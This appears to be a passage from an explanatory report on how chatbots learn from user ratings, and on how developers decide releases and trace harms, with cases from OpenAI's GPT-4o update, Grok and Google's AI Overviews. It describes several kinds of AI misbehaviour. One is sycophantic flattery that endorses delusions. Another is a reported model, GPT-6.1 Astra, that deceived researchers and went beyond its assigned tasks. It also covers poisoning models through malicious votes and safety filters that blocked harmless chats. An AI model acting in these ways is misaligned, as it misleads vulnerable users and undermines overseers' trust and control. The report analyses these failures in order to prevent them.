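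The researchers also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best response from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks barely changed as the sets grew. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, this means the covariance between the reward and the behaviour was close to zero on these prompts.

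The preference model was better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not reward the chatbot for improving. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. The result covers only one company's preference model, and another company's might lean in either direction. Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating training methods that use long-term outcomes for users instead of immediate satisfaction.

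### Malicious ratings

Some users will give dishonest ratings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that hostile feedback could bias a reward model towards particular social groups, political organisations or unscientific views. Attackers do not need access to the company's systems, because anyone can use the feedback form.

Researchers disagree about how easy it would be to corrupt a model through user feedback. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model, but the amount of bad data required may be impractical. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could cause lasting changes in a model's output for everyone. The changes included false facts, made-up financial news and less secure code.

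The difference probably depends on how a company uses its ratings. One person's votes should have little effect if they are a tiny part of a large and varied dataset, but could have much more if few other people rate the same subject and the company trains on the votes directly. Obscure subjects are therefore easier targets than popular ones. Similarly, the Pravda network's sites appeared mostly in answers on subjects with little reliable coverage.

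Companies can limit the influence of any one account, look for groups of accounts that vote alike, and check unusual claims against a reliable source before training on them. The first two measures require a way to link ratings from the same person, such as the random codes suggested above for raters. A determined attacker can still open many accounts.

### Limits on what a rating can do

Asking users again later is the most direct remedy for hasty ratings. A chatbot could ask a tenant after a month whether she got her deposit back, and give that answer more weight than her first rating. However, few people would reply, and those who did might not be typical. The company would also have to keep the conversation, or at least a link to it, until the answer arrived. A delayed rating can reveal only harm that the user has recognised, so it would not help someone who still believes a false claim.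 For factual questions, having an expert check the response is better than asking the user again.

Capping the weight of a signal limits how strongly training optimises for it. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, in which thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to a sycophantic model, suggests that the choice of weight can matter a lot. Meta judged a weight of 0.1 to be a healthy balance because the heart model's scores rose strongly while helpfulness scores fell only slightly. But at that weight, the share of messages containing "bye" had already almost tripled. A developer should therefore set the cap by measuring known side effects, such as unnecessary farewells or agreement with false claims, rather than waiting until the chatbot's behaviour looks odd.

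A separate safety reward helps to protect justified refusals, which users tend to rate poorly, but it also matters how the developer combines it with the other rewards. Meta paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so the safety model scored answers to hostile prompts while the heart model scored answers to everyday ones. A flattering answer to a distressed user could therefore earn a high reward without being scored for safety. It would be safer to apply both models to the same answers and reject any answer that fails the safety check, whatever its heart score. Han and colleagues suggest a similar condition for helpfulness. The booking experiment suggests that a chatbot may still learn to cause harm in ways that the check misses.

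Some conversations should not supply rewards. Hearts rose most in companionship and relationship support, and Claude's users showed the highest potential for disempowerment when they discussed relationships and lifestyle. A company could exclude ratings of conversations about these subjects, and about health crises, from training. Excluding whole subjects is better than trying to identify vulnerable people, because the company doesn't have to keep a list of who is lonely or ill, or rely on a classifier that will miss some of them.

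The chatbot then learns less from users in conversations where good answers are especially important. Developers can partly make up for this by paying clinicians or counsellors to judge answers to realistic examples. With users' permission, they can also keep reading complaints about these subjects, which can help staff find faults without being used as a reward in training.

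## Deciding whether to release an updated model

Limits on user ratings can fail, so a developer still has to decide whether the finished model is fit to release. OpenAI made the wrong decision in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it within about a week and reporters later interviewed many of its staff.

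### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI engineers built many candidate versions of an updated model and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In A/B tests, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

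| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, look good. A/B users like the update. Some expert testers feel that something is off. |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announces better "intelligence and personality". |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every chat. |
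| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account. |

Some of the flattery was comic, as when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model's responses had also fuelled anger, validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

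OpenAI stated as fact that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that no test in its release process specifically tracked sycophancy, and that it had launched the update despite testers' doubts. It was more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may each have contributed when combined, and it believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

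OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that staff traced the problem to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. This is plausible because preference training can amplify agreement. But neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so they can't establish how much of the sycophancy that reward caused.

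### Why the warnings did not stop the launch

The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A person who tells a chatbot about a grandiose plan isn't malicious, so these tests were unlikely to catch a model that encouraged him. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It tested for false statements and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

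OpenAI's account and the newspaper's differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem informally but nobody recorded it as a test result. If staff had already identified the problem, the missing test mattered less than the fact that nobody who saw the problem could stop the launch.

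There was some reason to overrule the testers, since their objection was vague and the A/B test had produced favourable data from real users. But, as with Meta's hearts, approval and return visits don't show that people are better off.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive a chatbot reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

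| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, endorsed vs criticised | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict of their own | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

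The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. They did not depend significantly on the tone of the reply or on whether participants believed a person had written it. Labelling replies "AI-generated" is therefore unlikely to protect people from bad advice.

These experiments had no neutral group. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people humbler. The participants were all in the US, and the experiments mainly measured their intentions rather than their later behaviour.

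*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This strengthens the doubt about Cheng and colleagues' comparison, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as believing you are right.

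Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

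Flattery may also make people more certain of false ideas. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer.

People still like this behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the quality of endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use the endorsing chatbot again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. A harmful change could therefore look like an improvement in an A/B test that measures ratings and return visits.

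The problem also appeared in models other than the update that OpenAI withdrew. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

### What the lawsuits allege

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how common these crises are, or whether the people would have become ill anyway.

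The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs seeking coordination allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to foster dependence through memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that plaintiffs also allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

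One of the 12 cases concerns Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. A related federal suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. That suit is going ahead too, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, testing too little between releases, and using sycophancy to increase engagement. Private plaintiffs have also continued to sue. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT helped a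 woman reduce her epilepsy medication to zero before her death.

These are allegations, and the faulty April update alone can explain few of them. It was available to all users for only about four days. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are among the plaintiffs, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update, and Soelberg's killing came more than three months after the rollback. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the coordinated cases concern GPT-4o more broadly.

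### How an average hides concentrated harm

Suppose 1,000 people each have one chat with the new version of a model, and 20 of them (2%) are vulnerable. If half of the vulnerable users' chats go wrong and everyone else's go well, only 10 of the 1,000 chats go wrong. The table compares this version with an older one that failed only one of the 20 vulnerable users.

| | 980 other users | 20 vulnerable users | All 1,000 |
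|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that go wrong, old version | 0 | 1 (5%) | 0.1% |
| Chats that go wrong, new version | 0 | 10 (50%) | 1% |
| Satisfied users, old version | 784 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80% |
| Satisfied users, new version | 833 (85%) | 17 (85%) | 85% |

A developer that looks only at satisfaction sees an improvement of five percentage points. Even the vulnerable users are more satisfied on average, which could happen if the chatbot agreed with their delusions. Yet if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had one such chat, 1% of the chats, or 5 million, would go wrong.

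Small A/B tests also include too few vulnerable people to reliably detect harm to them. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, though ChatGPT may not have caused them. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would contain about seven such users. If a new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected numbers would be 70 and 140, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

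A larger test helps only if the company looks for the right signs. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

### A release procedure

A developer should first list the behaviours that would block a release, such as endorsing a delusion or urging someone to cut off friends, and test for each. To test for sycophancy, the developer can describe the same quarrel from both sides and check whether the chatbot tells each person they are right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one by 2025.

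Such tests catch only the faults that someone has thought of. They can also lead developers to overcorrect. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who credited a chatbot's validation with improving a woman's mental health. Developers should therefore penalise bad advice rather than warmth. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not change people's judgement of the conflict, which supports this distinction.

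Reporting results by user group would expose the 50% failure rate in the example above. A developer could group users by how much they use the product, which it already records, to avoid identifying vulnerable people. In a month-long study of 981 people and a survey of more than 4,000 users, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but heavy users would still be a sensible group to check. Checking more groups also produces more false alarms, however. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a developer should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

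Tests also need to include long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Tests need to cover repeated short chats too, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

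Testing with simulated users is quick but unreliable. Trials with volunteers are more realistic, but a company that updates its model every few weeks can't run a three-week trial for each change. It could reserve such trials for changes to personality, memory or rewards. However, staff may misjudge which changes are minor, as OpenAI did when it expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

Someone must also have the authority to block a release because of a qualitative warning, even when the metrics look good. This could let one tester's dislike of a new tone delay an improvement for millions of people. A reasonable compromise is to let testers pause a launch for a few days if they provide example conversations. Other staff then try to reproduce the problem and build a quick test for it. If they can't, the launch goes ahead. A manager whose bonus depends on growth should not be able to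 cancel the pause alone.

A staged rollout limits how many people a missed fault can reach. The developer might release an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, checking for specific harms at each stage. OpenAI went from a small A/B test to all its users in about two days. A staged rollout still exposes the first users to the fault, and it delays safety fixes. A stage can easily be too small to reveal a rare failure. If a serious failure occurs in one chat in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 chats for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and then has to recognise it. Harm that builds up over weeks may appear only after the last stage.

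Finally, the developer should rehearse the rollback and decide beforehand which version to restore. OpenAI's change to the system prompt was a useful first step because it reduced much of the harm within hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version restored in the full rollback, called GG, was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A fallback model should therefore pass the same behavioural tests as a new one, even if that means restoring a version that is worse at coding.

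Withdrawing a model becomes harder once people are attached to it. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the old model every day. An abrupt withdrawal can distress the people who depend most on a model, so a fast rollback is best suited to an update that is only days old. For an older model, it is safer to give users notice and help them switch, unless the model is causing serious harm.

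### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI promised changes to its training, testing and release decisions. The public record on these promises is mixed.

| Promise in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Steer the model away from sycophancy | GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions |
| Let users choose between personalities | Users could choose "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" by late 2025 |
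| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year |
| Treat problems with behaviour as reasons to block a launch | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |

The growth goal put staff under pressure to increase daily use, one of the measures that had favoured HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees at the time that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goal does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a business target is not a training reward.

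The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of change. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so holding it back probably had a commercial cost.

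However, customers have their own reasons to reject an agent that deceives them or opens apps without permission, whereas many people enjoy flattery. OpenAI would find its promise harder to keep if an update won its A/B test but a few testers found it too agreeable.

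## Tracing a harm back to its cause

Rolling back an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can stop a harm without revealing which change caused it. A developer that doesn't know the cause may repeat it in the next model.

Suppose the tenant complains that her letter cited a statute that does not exist. The chatbot may have learned the false citation in training, found it on a web page, carried it over from an earlier chat, or made it up because it was instructed to sound authoritative. An investigator can test most of these explanations without opening the training data, so it makes sense to examine that data last.

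### Preserving and reproducing the fault

The investigator first saves the conversation and everything else the model received, including the system prompt, stored memories and search results, along with the model version. The tenant's screenshot isn't enough because, as Neumann and Singh point out, software may add saved preferences to a user's message, and developer instructions and platform rules can then change how the model handles it.

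Evidence of what caused a harm can disappear quickly. In July 2025 a CNN correspondent got xAI's chatbot Grok to write antisemitic text by asking for a white nationalist tone. CNN repeated the test over several days, but by that Sunday Grok no longer answered the same way, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. An investigator starting the following week would have needed a saved copy of the earlier version to reproduce the original behaviour.

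Reproducing the fault also guards against fabricated reports. Google's *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about absurd answers in the company's search summaries, reported that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy.

A single attempt to reproduce a fault proves little, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. One user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) described services that refused a request four times and complied on the fifth. The investigator should therefore send the same input a few hundred times and record how often the fault appears.

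### Changing one thing at a time

Next, the investigator changes one part of the system, keeps the rest fixed and measures the rate again.

| Change | If the fault stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new account with no memory or saved preferences | The user's history contributed | The fault doesn't need that history |
| Switch off search, or remove one retrieved page | A retrieved page contributed | The model can produce the fault without it |
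| Delete an instruction, or restore an older system prompt | The instruction contributed | The fault doesn't need that instruction |
| Restore the previous model | Something in the model update contributed | The fault is older, or lies outside the model |

Outsiders can run some of these tests. In May 2025 Grok told users that it had instructions to address "white genocide" in South Africa. CNBC Africa reports that CNBC got the same responses from several accounts, so one user's history was unlikely to be the cause. xAI later blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

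Testing one change at a time can mislead an investigator when causes interact. Suppose the invented statute appears in 20% of letters, but in only 1% if the investigator either deletes the instruction to sound authoritative or restores the older model. Then the instruction and the model update both contributed, and fixing either would have prevented most of the harm. Suppose instead that the model learned the false statute in training and a web page also repeats it. Removing the page or retraining the model has no effect on its own, because the other source remains. The investigator would wrongly conclude that neither source contributed unless someone also tested both changes together.

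If the model update contributed, the investigator looks for the stage of training at which the fault appeared by testing the copies of the model that developers usually save during training. If the pretrained copy already produces the false statute, it probably comes from web text. If the statute becomes common only after RLHF, the ratings are a more likely cause, and the investigator can check whether the reward model scores letters with invented statutes above letters without them. If it does, the investigator then looks for the comparisons that led it to score them higher and reads the guidelines that raters had at the time.

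The most convincing test of whether particular data caused a harm is to retrain the model without it. That is affordable for a small fine-tuning set but not for trillions of words of web text, so developers often retrain a smaller model or repeat only part of the training instead. Outsiders usually can't do either, because they lack the data and the saved copies of the model.

### Grok in July 2025

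On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X, xAI's social network. xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), describes a version of the procedure above. Its staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stopped, and identified three lines as responsible. These lines said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that they led Grok to put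 engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread.

Reporters had been looking at a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's published prompt over the preceding weekend. The instruction was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them. PBS and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) both linked this line to the posts, and xAI removed it on the Tuesday, the same day it disabled the bot. Because xAI made so many changes that day, nobody outside the company could tell which one mattered. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the published version includes everything the software adds.

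Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits xAI's finding that it echoed the users it was answering, but The Decoder reported that some antisemitic replies appeared without clear context or prompting.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely to be the main cause than a prompt. He said he would have expected xAI to train the model against hate speech or run a filter to catch it. The tests xAI later published answer part of his objection, since he spoke before seeing them and was judging the line about politically incorrect claims rather than the three lines xAI later named.

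xAI's published tests only partly explain why Grok became hateful, because they varied its instructions but not the underlying language model. xAI said the fault was independent of that model. To support that claim, it would have to give the same instructions and posts to models with different training. If another model became blunt but not hateful, Grok's training was also a cause.

There are reasons to suspect that Grok's training contributed to the posts. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, adds that Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts, and that xAI's onboarding documents told its raters to look out for "woke ideology". Snoswell doesn't know whether xAI used the facts, and he considers the published prompt a likely key factor. On the public evidence, the prompt's instructions triggered the posts, but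 how much the training data contributed is unknown.

A week later xAI found a related fault in its newer model, Grok 4. Willison reports that when users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. News of the earlier failure had therefore contributed to the new one. xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This was sensible, but the same problem could arise for any person or company that becomes the subject of a viral joke.

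### Glue on pizza

Google made AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, available to everyone in the US in May 2024. Within days, one recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that people traced some of the strange advice to joke comments posted about ten years earlier.

Google said that the summaries draw on its web rankings and don't simply generate text from training data. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Another summary based its answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about the subject, so there were few other pages to draw on. A filter based on a site's reputation would have let the article through.

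Retrieval was thus the immediate cause, but a model that recognised the jokes could have ignored them. Google made more than a dozen changes to address both problems, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on user-written content that could mislead. Fortune (2024) reported that the glue answer still sometimes appeared in June. It also cited the marketing company BrightEdge, which found that the share of searches showing a summary had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed these figures, saying that BrightEdge had used an unrepresentative set of searches.

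In January 2026 the Guardian reported more serious errors. One summary had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Doctors usually recommend the reverse, and specialists warned that following the advice could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The Guardian also found misleading summaries about liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that Google had removed the summaries for two such questions. But slightly reworded questions could still produce one, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A repair should therefore work for the original question and a range of paraphrases.

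Google said in 2024 that it had built its AI search summaries to show only information that top web results support. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that, in one analysis, the cited sources didn't support one in nine claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the figure doesn't show how often health advice is wrong. But it suggests that bad web pages are only part of the problem, because a summary can also make claims that a good page doesn't support. Saving the retrieved pages lets an investigator tell these two faults apart.

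### Is data governance to blame?

These cases support the objection that people blame data for faults of prompting, design or misuse. Cleaning Grok's training data might not have stopped the July posts, and deleting the pizza joke from Google's training data would have left it on the web for the search system to find. CNN's test involved misuse of a sort, since the correspondent asked for the offensive tone. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* criticises how Google presents the warnings that its medical summaries may be wrong. The placement of a warning is a matter of design, and changing the data would not fix it.

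Instructions and retrieved pages also need governing. Grok's prompt had already caused trouble twice in 2025 before the July incident. In February, users found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI said an employee had added the line and the company removed it once people pointed it out. After the unauthorised change in May, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but the July instructions still stayed live for 16 hours. Requiring a second person to approve each change and testing the complete prompt before release would have been simple ways to reduce this risk.

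Data governance easily covers retrieved pages, because someone has to decide which sources a system may use and for which questions. A forum may be a good source on pizza ovens but a poor one on liver tests. System prompts are more like software, and calling every bad instruction a data fault would stretch the term. However they are classified, both need an owner, a version history and a test, and an investigator should name the part that failed instead of blaming "the AI" or "the data".

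### Records that make tracing possible

An investigator can only compare versions that somebody has kept. The table shows what different records could reveal about the tenant's letter.

| Record | What it contains | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how a team made a dataset, what is in it, and its intended uses | The legal texts came from only one country |
| Provenance log | Where each document came from and what the developer did to it | Which site supplied the false statute |
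| Versioned guidelines | The instructions behind each label | Raters didn't have to check citations |
| Feedback log | Who reported a problem, what the team changed, and the effect | Someone had reported invented statutes before |
| Prompt and retrieval log | The instructions and web pages the model received | A new instruction preceded the first complaint |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that teams document a dataset by answering a list of questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and maintenance. The format was partly modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Answering them takes time, and the answers are only as reliable as the people writing them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted even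 the licence for over 70% of them.

Datasheets usually describe a dataset at one moment, but products keep changing. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a running record that starts with the current data, models and test results. Each later entry records whom the team consulted and why, what those people said, and which updates the team considered. For each update, the entry also records where and when the team made it, why, and how it affected test results. The log can include changes to prompts, which the researchers consider worth tracking even though prompts are not necessarily data or model parameters.

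In the tenant's case, an entry might record that a housing lawyer reported invented statutes in 12 of 100 letters, that the team changed the raters' guidelines, and that the next model invented statutes in 4 of 100. This format works better for a lawyer's review than for a million thumbs-down clicks, which a team could log in batches with links to the underlying ratings.

These records help little if nobody has the authority to act on them. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use. They argue that datasheets and similar documents don't capture how an organisation builds oversight, escalation and accountability into its daily work. A useful record would therefore also name who can pause the system.

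Logs create a privacy risk, because a complete record of the tenant's chat includes her address. A company could keep everyone's detailed logs for a short time, and keep a user's logs longer only if that user complains and agrees to it. Some laws require developers to keep certain records.

### Estimating which examples shaped an answer

Training data attribution estimates which training examples made a particular output more likely. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, which is hopeless with billions of documents. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical shortcut for machine learning:

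influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Each g is a gradient, a list of the small changes to the model's parameters that would make a given text more likely. If the gradients for the false statute and a training document point in similar directions, learning the document probably made the statute more likely. H describes how sharply the model's overall error rises as its parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to changes that only slightly raise the error on the rest of the training data.

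For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 8 billion × 8 billion entries, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did so for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence was typically spread over many passages, so there may be no single document responsible for a harm that developers could delete.

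In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire training set of 160 billion tokens for passages that had influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. To check the results, they trained the model a little further on those passages and measured how much more likely it became to state a given fact. The passages their method picked had more effect than those from an ordinary text search, but the text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. A document that contains the false statute may therefore not be the one that most influenced the model to state it.

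Accuracy is still a problem for methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data. Researchers test these methods by predicting how a model would change without certain examples, then retraining it without them and comparing the results. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the real effects in large models. The paper's own method was nearly exact in its experiments, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains. That may be worthwhile for a small fine-tuning set and one serious harm, but not for thousands of complaints about a model trained on trillions of words.

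Searching for copied text takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an open model's answer with trillions of training tokens and finds word-for-word matches within seconds. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The data may still be the cause when there is no match, because a model can learn a false claim from pages that word it differently.

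For the tenant's letter, an investigator could first search for the statute's name, then use attribution to shortlist other documents. Fine-tuning a small model with and without those documents would test whether they matter. Tracing a fault to a rating is harder, because the rating affects the reward model, which affects the chatbot.

### Getting reports to someone who can act

A harm can be traced only after someone learns about it. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. The claim that users have no channel is too strong for products with feedback forms, but a complaint that goes into a training set may not reach an investigator.

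Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. A few had tried to report harmful experiences and were deflected, blamed or ignored. One said that when people raised problems on a companion app's forum, the lead developer suggested they must have said something to prompt the behaviour. The same user said the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at the companion app Replika, who suggested the user had probably attempted a jailbreak. A third had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for over a month.

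The researchers recruited volunteers from Reddit communities and did not try to verify what they reported, so the interviews can't show how often companies ignore complaints. The developer's explanation may have been right in some cases, since companion apps do pick up themes from their users. The developer could test it by reading the saved conversation to see what the user had said, and by checking whether the behaviour also appeared in a new account without that history. Blaming users without checking ignores this evidence.

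Some complaints are about the safeguards. One participant felt punished when a safety system changed the chatbot's tone, and another said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. A complaint team that looks only for dangerous answers would miss these problems.

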